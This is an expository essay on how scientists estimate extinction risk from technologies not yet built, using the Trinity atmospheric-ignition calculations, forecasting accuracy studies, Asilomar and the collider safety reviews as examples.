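# Estimating extinction risk from technologies that exist only in theory

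## What is being estimated, and why no record can supply it

Extinction risk from an unbuilt technology is the probability that the technology, once built, will end the human species. Scientists have argued over such probabilities for the first atomic bomb, particle colliders, self-copying machines, bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, and advanced artificial intelligence. The estimates matter chiefly for deciding whether to build the technology at all. Unlike an insurer's figures, they can't be based on records of how often the event has happened.

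The atomic bomb seems to be the first case that anyone took seriously. In July 1942 a handful of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how such a weapon might function. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. In a 1991 interview, later published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Teller came to the office one day and asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can collide and become oxygen and carbon, releasing energy. The worry was that a bomb might make the air hot enough to start this reaction, which could then spread through the whole atmosphere.

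Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group with Teller, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Philip Ball, Nautilus) dates the visit to July 1943, but Bethe's account and *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) point to 1942. Compton later recalled thinking it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance. In an interview archived on Web of Stories, Teller recalled that for Compton the matter was one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate place to work.

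Bethe soon calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely, and Konopinski and others later repeated the calculation more thoroughly. Before Bethe had an answer, Compton needed to know how likely an unbuilt bomb was to do something that no bomb had ever done and that nobody would survive to learn from.

### One number, three factors

Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which no civilisation ever recovers. An unbuilt technology is one that nobody has made, though a theory describes how it would work. It may be a year away or may never arrive. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) distinguishes physical possibility, where no law of nature forbids a thing, from technical possibility, where humans can actually build it. Many speculative machines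 are so far known to be possible only in the physical sense.

Published estimates mix extinction with lesser disasters. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) explicitly count civilisational collapse and other major catastrophes as "existential risk". In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg say that researchers have estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, but the figures they give as an example, between 0.00003% and 5%, are for scenarios that could end in irreversible collapse. People might well survive such a collapse, so it would be a mistake to record the 5% as a probability of extinction.

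Even once the outcome is fixed, the estimate has three parts:

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(catastrophe | built) × P(everyone dies | catastrophe)

The upright bar means "given that". A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. Here, it is the share of futures containing the device in which the device causes a catastrophe. Each event in this chain can happen only if the one before it has, so multiplying the factors gives the exact probability of the last event, with no need to assume that the events are independent. The estimate also needs a date, because the device is more likely to be built by 2100 than by 2050.

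Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that somebody builds a certain device this century is 1 in 5, the chance that it then causes a global catastrophe is 1 in 10, and the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone is 1 in 20. The risk of extinction from the device is the product, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. A newspaper that reports "a 10% risk of human extinction" has quoted only the middle factor and overstated the risk a hundredfold. A government deciding whether to build the device would make the opposite mistake if it relied on the 1 in 1,000, which is low partly because it includes the futures in which nobody builds the device. If the government builds it, the risk is 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200, which is five times as high.

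Nordmann calls dropping the first factor "foreshortening the conditional". A writer begins with "if this technology became possible" and by the end of the sentence treats its arrival as settled. His clearest example is about ageing research. It is fair to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann concludes that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not squander it on incredible futures. That conclusion goes further than the error warrants. Compton, for example, was right to care about the conditional figure, because he had a say in whether anyone would build the bomb.

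The last factor gets the least attention, perhaps because a global catastrophe already sounds like extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat it as a separate stage, at which a disaster still has to reach everyone. People live scattered over the planet, some go months without outside contact, and some have several years' worth of stored food, so for most disasters the factor should be well below one. For a burning atmosphere it is one, or very nearly one, which is why the physicists of 1942 could put all their effort into the middle factor. Both factors also depend on how an analyst defines "catastrophe". If the definition requires a billion deaths instead of a million, the middle factor shrinks and the last one grows, but their product stays the same, so two experts can disagree about both factors and still give the same probability of extinction.

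### Frequency, credence and Knight's distinction

When there have been no trials, the meaning of a "1 in 10" risk depends on the account of probability used. On the frequentist account, a probability reflects how often an outcome occurs when a situation repeats. For a device that nobody has switched on, the frequency of disaster is zero cases out of zero trials, which is undefined, not zero. On the Bayesian account, a probability is a credence, or degree of belief. A person starts with a prior, which is their credence before seeing a given piece of evidence, and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it when the evidence arrives. In most sciences, later data correct a poor prior, but Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about extinction is so sparse that the final estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

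People easily confuse the two kinds of probability, as they did with the bomb. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton supposedly said that the calculated odds of igniting the atmosphere had come out just low enough to proceed. Sources disagree on the number. Horgan gives it as slightly less than one in three million, while Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives slightly less than three in a million, about nine times as high. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus quotes him as saying that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

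Bethe has a point that whether the air can sustain the reaction is not a matter of chance. But by Bethe's account, Compton never saw the calculations, and someone in that position can reasonably be 99% or 99.999% sure that the experts are right. If the figure of three in a million meant anything, it measured somebody's confidence in the physics, since it could not have measured how often atmospheres burn.

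Two decades earlier, the economist Frank Knight had drawn a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) between measurable uncertainty, which he called "risk", and the unmeasurable kind, for which he kept the word "uncertainty". A commentary on the book from the Foundation for Economic Education illustrates his two ways of getting a measurement. People can calculate from the nature of the thing, as with the 1 in 6 chance for each face of a die, or count past cases, as with warehouse fires. Compton had no record of burnt and unburnt planets to count, and no symmetry divided the bomb's possible effects into equally likely outcomes.

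In Knight's vocabulary, "extinction risk" from an unbuilt technology is mostly a misnomer, though the phrase is too well established to give up. Still, physics can sometimes settle the question without counting past cases, by showing that a process cannot occur, as Bethe believed he had done. People can also hold a credence and act on it where no measurement exists, but they cannot expect everyone else to arrive at the same number, so they should explain their reasons.

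### Why the estimate has to be theoretical

The astronomer Carl Sagan faced the same difficulty in predicting the effects of nuclear war, even though he had close to 50,000 real warheads to reason about. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, began by conceding that apocalyptic predictions "require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. He then admitted that the long-term consequences of nuclear war were not open to experimental verification, "at least not more than once". A sensible listener wants more evidence for a prediction of a bigger disaster, but less direct evidence is available.

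For an unbuilt technology the argument runs on four premises:

1. The device does not exist, so nobody has watched it work.
2. Humanity can go extinct only once, so human extinction has no frequency.
3. Nobody would be left to record it, so any record that people consult will show no cases.
4. Nobody may trigger it on purpose to find out.

If all four hold, the estimate has to come from reasoning about something other than the event itself, but each of the four is weaker than it looks.

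**The device does not exist.** Often a precursor does, meaning a working system that shares some properties with the unbuilt technology but lacks the feared capability. Physicists had fused light nuclei in a particle accelerator in 1932, ten years before Teller asked his question. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* argues that a pre-war experiment in Michigan, which none of the participants ever explicitly cited, probably contributed to Konopinski's proposal at Berkeley to use tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Accelerator experiments could not show whether a fusion reaction would keep itself going in open air, which was what Teller had asked. People can learn a lot from a precursor about the properties it shares with the feared device, but they cannot observe the feared capability in it.

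Humanity can go extinct only once, but the mechanism that would cause extinction may have operated many times on a smaller scale. Nuclear winter, the prolonged cold that Sagan and his colleagues predicted from dust and smoke blocking the sun, had natural analogues. In *Nuclear Winter*, a magazine article for general readers, Sagan (1983) recounts how his group calculated the surface cooling that dust in the Martian atmosphere should cause, then did the same for large volcanic eruptions on Earth. The predicted cooling, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. They turned to nuclear war only afterwards.

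This is evidence about the middle factor, but it is limited. A model that correctly predicts a temperature change of a fraction of a degree may not be accurate for a far larger one, and the black, oily smoke of burning cities is a different material from volcanic dust. Volcanic eruptions also cannot show whether the survivors of a nuclear war would find enough to eat.

**Human extinction would leave nobody to record it.** This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only worlds with surviving observers can be observed. However probable an event that kills all observers was, people looking back will find that it never happened. Beard and colleagues call the resulting gap in the historical record an "anthropic shadow". A bet on the world's destruction has the same problem, because no winner would survive to collect. Enrico Fermi jokingly took such bets just before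 the first atomic test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test.

The effect is at full strength only when the last factor is close to one, since a catastrophe that spares some people leaves witnesses. It also matters less before the device exists, because there is no track record yet to distort. Evidence from elsewhere can avoid the problem. Evidence from Martian dust, unlike evidence from the Earth's past, is free of it because no astronomer's existence depended on the weather on Mars.

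**Nobody may trigger it on purpose.** This premise is a rule of conduct, which people can break, and in a sense the Trinity physicists did. If Teller's worry had been correct, their test would have caused the catastrophe, and they went ahead because they had calculated that it would not. They were also short of time. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and a postponement would have sent him into the talks without knowing whether he had a bomb. Ord adds that wartime secrecy kept the calculations from any outside review. Seidel writes in *The Berkeley summer study* that Bethe's theoretical refutation never entirely dispelled the worry, which lasted until the test. The test did provide an observation, but only after the decision to run it had been made.

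A small-scale trial is the more responsible course, provided the danger shows up at small scale. Nuclear tests did not reveal the danger of nuclear winter. Before the treaty of 1963 ended their atmospheric testing, the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hundreds of megatons in the open air, and nobody detected a climatic effect. Sagan explained why this doesn't show that the climate would be safe in a nuclear war. The explosions were spread over many years, while a major war might set off five to seven thousand megatons almost at once. The tests also took place over desert scrub, coral atolls, tundra and wasteland, where they started no fires and so produced none of the smoke that was the main danger. Only someone who already had a theory of nuclear winter would have known to look for smoke.

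## How forecasts about unbuilt technologies have fared

People have made claims about technologies ahead of the evidence for well over a century. Sagan's group, for example, proposed a theory of nuclear winter that no war had tested. A few researchers have gone back to check such claims, but most of their work covers whether and when somebody built a device. Much less of it covers how the device then affected the world, which is what an estimate of extinction risk needs.

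In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions about technology in that period with their predictions about its effects. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about effects did significantly worse, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. The historian Jill Lepore reached a similar but less precise conclusion when she reread a 1968 book of forecasts for 2018. She wrote that people had invented most of the expected machines, but that the consequences were "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018).

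### Why effects are harder to foresee than feasibility

A forecaster can show that a machine is possible with one design that works, but predicting its effects requires knowing which design people will settle on, and that is usually still undecided. For example, a nuclear chain reaction can heat water in a power plant or destroy a city, depending on what people build.

People also decide how to use a technology after it is built. According to *Taking apart the roads ahead*, ARPANET users in the 1970s hardly foresaw the growth of its successor, the Internet. Bill Gates had to rewrite his book *The Road Ahead* a year after it came out because he had not predicted the burst of public interest in the Internet. Sometimes people reject a use that is feasible. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000, including the use of nuclear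 explosives for digging and mining. The United States had already blasted a huge crater in Nevada to test the idea. It worked, but the fallout made it undesirable.

Opponents and safeguards also adapt. Kahn and Wiener's list also included cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. A forecaster can't tell whether such a defence is achievable by studying the interceptor alone, because an attacker who sees it coming can add decoys or more warheads. Forecasters also have to predict what else will exist by the time the technology does. How many people an engineered virus would kill depends on the vaccines, hospitals and air travel of the year in which it escapes, which can't be inferred from the virus's design.

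These difficulties are smaller when physics determines the outcome. If an atomic bomb could have set fire to the atmosphere, neither the way people used it nor any safeguard would have changed the result. The difficulties are greatest for technologies whose danger depends on how people respond.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a society can still change a technology's course early in its life, but nobody knows enough then about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite this dilemma without engaging deeply with his arguments.

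The dilemma arises early on from a shortage of knowledge, for the reasons just given, and later from what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies, firms and habits grow up around a successful technology until they depend on it, so changing it means changing them as well. A city laid out for cars can't easily do without them, even if its residents have learned a lot about exhaust fumes.

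Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind Collingridge's argument, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to intervene. They doubt that any of these holds for modern research, where scientists often pursue a stated purpose from the start and other people can question that purpose at that stage. They also point out that Collingridge was vague about what counts as early or late.

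Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed. Since mistakes are inevitable, he argued, a society should favour technologies whose mistakes it can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling list his suggestions, which include keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few enormous ones, and choosing low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown. This advice is sensible for power stations but fails for an extinction risk, because the correction has to come after the mistake, when nobody would be left to make it. Collingridge assumed that late control would be expensive, but in this case it would be impossible.

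One piece of his advice still holds, that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Switching on a device that might kill everyone is such a decision if the danger appears only at full scale. Liebert and Schmidt object that anyone who took his criteria seriously might end up developing no new technologies. This objection is fair against a general rule, but weaker against a rule limited to the few devices that could credibly cause extinction. Somebody would still have to judge which devices those are, and do so early, when knowledge is scarce.

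### What the scoring studies measured

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to independently rate each of the 100 forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 ("Okay") or lower, and about 45% met that standard. Pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best rated, while human hibernation, for hours or for months, was among the worst. Forecasts about computing and communications did much better than those in other fields, with about 80% correct. Albright attributed this to sustained trends.

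Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how sure the forecasters were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers their confidence from two remarks in the book. Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation on their main list was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 5/6, or 83%, so they presumably thought everything on the main list was likelier than that. If so, they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser acknowledges a milder reading of the first remark, on which they were still overconfident, but less so.

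Albright scored one book, but Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a larger sample in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. It contained 310 verified forecasts, and a follow-up in 2012 enlarged it to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Of the nine forecast attributes tested, only method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so there is no simple correction for optimism.

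That is discouraging for anyone estimating the risk from an unbuilt technology, who often looks decades ahead and has no series of past catastrophes to extrapolate. A trend may help estimate when people could build the device, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that the device kills everyone.

A later study seems to confirm the advantage of quantitative methods, until one looks at where the forecasts came from. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead, and managed to verify 435. They covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. A forecast normally succeeded if the event fell within 30% of the forecast interval on either side of the date, so a forecast made in 1970 for the year 2000 had nine years' grace each way. On that fairly generous rule 152 of the 435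 succeeded, or 35%. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%. Leaving out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, the results by method were:

| Method | Successes | Verified forecasts | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% | 4 |
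| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% | 1 |

Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the bottom row measures that study as much as it measures experts. Success rates also varied widely among documents that used the same method. Among those based on quantitative trends, a NASA report on space had 19 successful forecasts out of 28, while a United Nations report on agriculture had 2 out of 10.

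Luke Muehlhauser had commissioned this work for the funder Open Philanthropy, but in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) he concluded that he could learn little from past exercises. Forecasters had often been too vague. The RAND study, for example, predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether a chess computer qualifies. Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, which matters because someone who is right half the time is well calibrated at 50% confidence but badly overconfident at 90%. There was usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, to separate hard forecasts from easy ones. Fye's and Mullins's teams had compared forecasts with random guessing, but he found those comparisons unconvincing.

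Muehlhauser knew of no study that avoided these problems and scored a large, varied collection of forecasts over ten years or more. Forecasting tournaments avoid many of the problems, but most questions in the best-known tournament covered only the next one to six months. Progress since then has been slow. In May 2026, New Space Economy still relied on the 2012 dataset.

A forecaster's score also depends on who does the grading. Hines reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were exactly right, but Luu, who independently graded a number of well-known futurists, gave him 7%. The two counts may not cover the same predictions, but the gap is wide enough to rule out trusting forecasters to grade themselves. H. G. Wells did much better. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the retired analyst Paul Crabtree judged about 80% of the predictions in Wells's 1901 book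 *Anticipations* at least partly right, though "partly" leaves a lot of room for generous grading.

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, drawn from a collection of 257 AI predictions. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to earlier dates that had already passed unfulfilled. When a forecast stays the same distance ahead for decades, it probably reflects the habits of forecasters more than the state of the field. This is a reason to discount those dates, but it doesn't show that later forecasts based on better evidence are wrong, and it has no bearing on what human-level AI would do once it arrived.

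### Atomic power, 1933

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His colleagues at Cambridge had split lithium nuclei the year before by firing protons at them. Each hit released energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than the hits released.

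Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and was irritated. He later recalled that the idea of a chain reaction came to him soon after, as he crossed a street. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the reaction would sustain itself without an accelerator. Eighty doublings turn one neutron into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard filed for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The first chain reaction ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

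Rutherford was right to rule out the one mechanism for atomic power that he considered, but he spoke as if he had ruled out all of them. This is a more exact lesson than the usual one, that experts should never call anything impossible. Szilard stated the condition under which Rutherford's conclusion would fail. Because the danger followed from the same physics as the power, he could immediately foresee an explosive too.

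Szilard was less certain than he looks in hindsight. He did not know whether a suitable element existed, and one of his early candidates was beryllium, which does not work. In December 1938, after years of failed searching, he wrote to the Admiralty to suggest that it withdraw the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the evidence that uranium splits. A reasonable person in 1933 might well have given atomic power a low probability, though not as low as "moonshine" implies. The historian John Jenkin has argued that even Rutherford took the prospect more seriously in private.

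### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, but the organisms that worried people were still hypothetical. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses.

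Roughly 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They had no recorded infections to study and no agreed estimate of how likely one was. They sorted the experiments by suspected danger and matched each class to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. For the riskier work, they also asked for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few experiments should not go ahead at all. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within about three years, as test results came in. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and fed the living bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus.

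People can act sensibly on a hypothetical harm without putting a number on it, as long as they can rank the dangers and loosen the rules later. The controls agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA were easy to reverse, as Collingridge would recommend five years later. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with accidents but not deliberate misuse.

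The absence of a disaster since then is harder to interpret. The forecasting consultant John Vanston observes that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act on them. If laboratories had kept the strictest containment, nobody could now tell whether the alarm was false or the precautions had worked. But they relaxed it, and decades of work under lighter rules have caused no known harm to public health, which suggests that the biologists of 1974 overestimated the danger of most of these experiments. That does not make the pause a mistake, since they could not have known this at the time. The record also does not show that the experiments that stayed under tight control were safe.

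### Why catastrophic effects go unscored

Asilomar is unusual because it allows some test of a warning about a technology's effects. Scorers need an event and a date, and Mullins's rules excluded causal forecasts and those hedged with words such as "perhaps". Warnings about unbuilt technologies are often both causal and hedged, as in "if people build this, it might cause that".

Wording forecasts more precisely would only partly solve the problem of testing them. Suppose that experts put the chance of a global catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for each of 100 new technologies, that the risks are independent, and that people build all of them. If the experts are right, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the true risks are ten times higher, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Building all 100 without a global catastrophe would therefore favour the experts' estimate over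 the higher one by only about 2.5 to 1. For extinction, the observation selection effect makes the test even weaker.

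## Limits set by known physics for the first atomic bomb and particle colliders

Past forecasts are a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. But if people know how the catastrophe would have to work, they can sometimes calculate whether it is possible. Physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and half a century later, whether particle colliders could cause a catastrophe.

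### The energy balance of burning air

The best-known version of the ignition calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, so it isn't a record of what the physicists knew at the time of the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on the subject in 1943. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that he thought the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with later bombs, because at Trinity the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts.

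The calculation compares two rates. Burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The gain comes from nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough to overcome their electric repulsion and fuse. The products share their energy with the surrounding nuclei, which pass some of it to the electrons. Electrons radiate when they swerve near a nucleus, and since air is transparent to this radiation, the energy escapes. The physicists expressed the margin as a safety factor:

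safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the factor stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

In 1946 nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they lacked a value. They assumed that nuclei reacted every time they touched, which gave each pair a cross-section, or effective target area, of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). By comparison, the measured cross-section for neutrons striking nitrogen peaked at around an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of usable energy and, at first, that all of it stayed where it was released. They considered a bomb that filled the air with steam from the ocean, and found that the extra hydrogen would not add much.

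Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the safety factor fell quickly as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. A temperature of 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, several thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would have had to heat a large volume of air, because fast particles would escape a small fireball before giving up their energy. The physicists considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to a temperature of 10 MeV would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. A much larger hydrogen bomb was harder to rule out as a danger, since less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb.

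They also argued that in that case a spreading burn would put itself out. In a large enough fireball, radiation collides with hot electrons on its way out and takes more energy from them. This process, a form of Compton scattering, strengthens as the fireball grows. The report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints in part, therefore concludes that a chain reaction in air is impossible even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

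The three physicists were less confident on the last page, where they left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also warned that even a burn that stopped within a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide, through its shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

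The margin of 1.6 is safer than it looks, because the physicists calculated it after exaggerating the danger at several points, and at a temperature that no bomb they were considering could reach. But exaggerating the known quantities doesn't protect against a process that nobody has thought of, which is why the last page matters.

LA-602 contains no figure like the "three in a million" from Buck's interview with Compton. Its calculation gives a ratio of two rates. Converting that ratio into odds would require judging how likely each input was to be badly wrong, which the report does not do. This fits Bethe's view that Buck had misunderstood Compton, though Bethe expressed more certainty than the report's last page does.

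### Later checks on the calculation

Repeated questions from outsiders prompted most of the further work. Before an underwater bomb test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, worried that the explosion might set off fusion in the sea. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear of an "ultimate catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, replied on its behalf in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975).

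By then, experimenters had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react at energies close to what they need to overcome their repulsion. The rate fell off at lower energies as theory predicted, and these measurements replaced one of the largest guesses in LA-602. Batzel also gave a simpler argument that air is too thin for burning nitrogen to keep it hot. Even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, the energy would heat the air and its radiation to an equilibrium temperature of less than 0.0015 MeV, with more than 99% of the energy in the radiation.

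His laboratory then simulated a 375-megaton explosion, using a nitrogen cross-section five times as large as the geometric one. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. Stars provided independent evidence, since they have contained nitrogen at high temperatures for billions of years and nobody has observed an anomalously fast reaction in them.

Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, also at Livermore, published a fuller analysis in 1979. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They also calculated that an ocean with 20 times as much deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that fuses most easily, could burn if a bomb of 20 million megatons ignited it. That is about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. The size of the trigger matters as much as the fuel, because Batzel's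 team had found that 500 megatons would not start a spreading burn even in pure heavy water. This kind of result is more informative than a simple "no" because it shows how wrong the physics would have to be for the danger to be real.

### What people feared from colliders

A particle collider accelerates beams of particles and crashes them into one another. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei at record energies. That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner asking about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the affair, Wilczek also mentioned, apparently as an afterthought, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of another kind of dangerous object,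 the strangelet. Newspapers reported this. Brookhaven's director commissioned a review from four physicists, including Wilczek, and they published a version of it as Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (1999), *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

The first of the three scenarios considered was a microscopic black hole that swallows matter until it has consumed the Earth. The second was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

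The third concern was the strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, while strange matter would also contain many strange quarks. Theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a positive charge would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and behave like an odd atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and the process would repeat. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe the end result as a ball of strange matter with about the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

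Jaffe and colleagues needed only a rough calculation for black holes. On a scale where 1 means that a black hole forms, they put the most extreme collision at RHIC at about 10⁻²². For strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, to be dangerous, they listed four conditions that would all have to hold: strange matter is stable in bulk, strangelets last long enough to do harm, their stable form is negatively charged, and a collision can make them. They thought each condition unlikely, especially the last, because a strangelet is cold and dense while the debris of a collision is extremely hot, and they repeated a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace.

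They also put a number on the last condition. Experiments at lower energies had shown how rarely protons and neutrons stick together in the debris. Each additional one multiplies the probability by about 0.02, and each unit of strangeness by an estimated further 0.2. A clump of two forms roughly once per collision. For a negative strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and 22 units of strangeness, that gives

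0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

per collision. Over the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions that physicists expected in RHIC's lifetime, the probability comes to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

That exponent is not a precise estimate, since the model describes ordinary nuclei and may not apply to strange matter. But the conclusion holds even with a large error in the inputs. Doubling both factors would multiply the result by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, and it would still be only around 10⁻²³.

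### Counting nature's collisions

Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that it was difficult to give a compelling bound on vacuum decay from theory alone, so they turned to cosmic rays. These fast particles from space have been colliding with other matter, and with one another, for billions of years.

If N natural collisions have caused no catastrophe, the chance of one per collision is probably not much above 1/N, so an experiment that makes n collisions of the same kind carries a risk of at most about n/N. Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied this argument to vacuum decay in 1983. They counted the collisions in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which something travelling at the speed of light could have reached us by now. With updated data, Jaffe and colleagues counted about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies. For RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, this gives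 a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Heavy nuclei such as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and both colliding nuclei have to be heavy, so the bound for them is 10¹⁰ times weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

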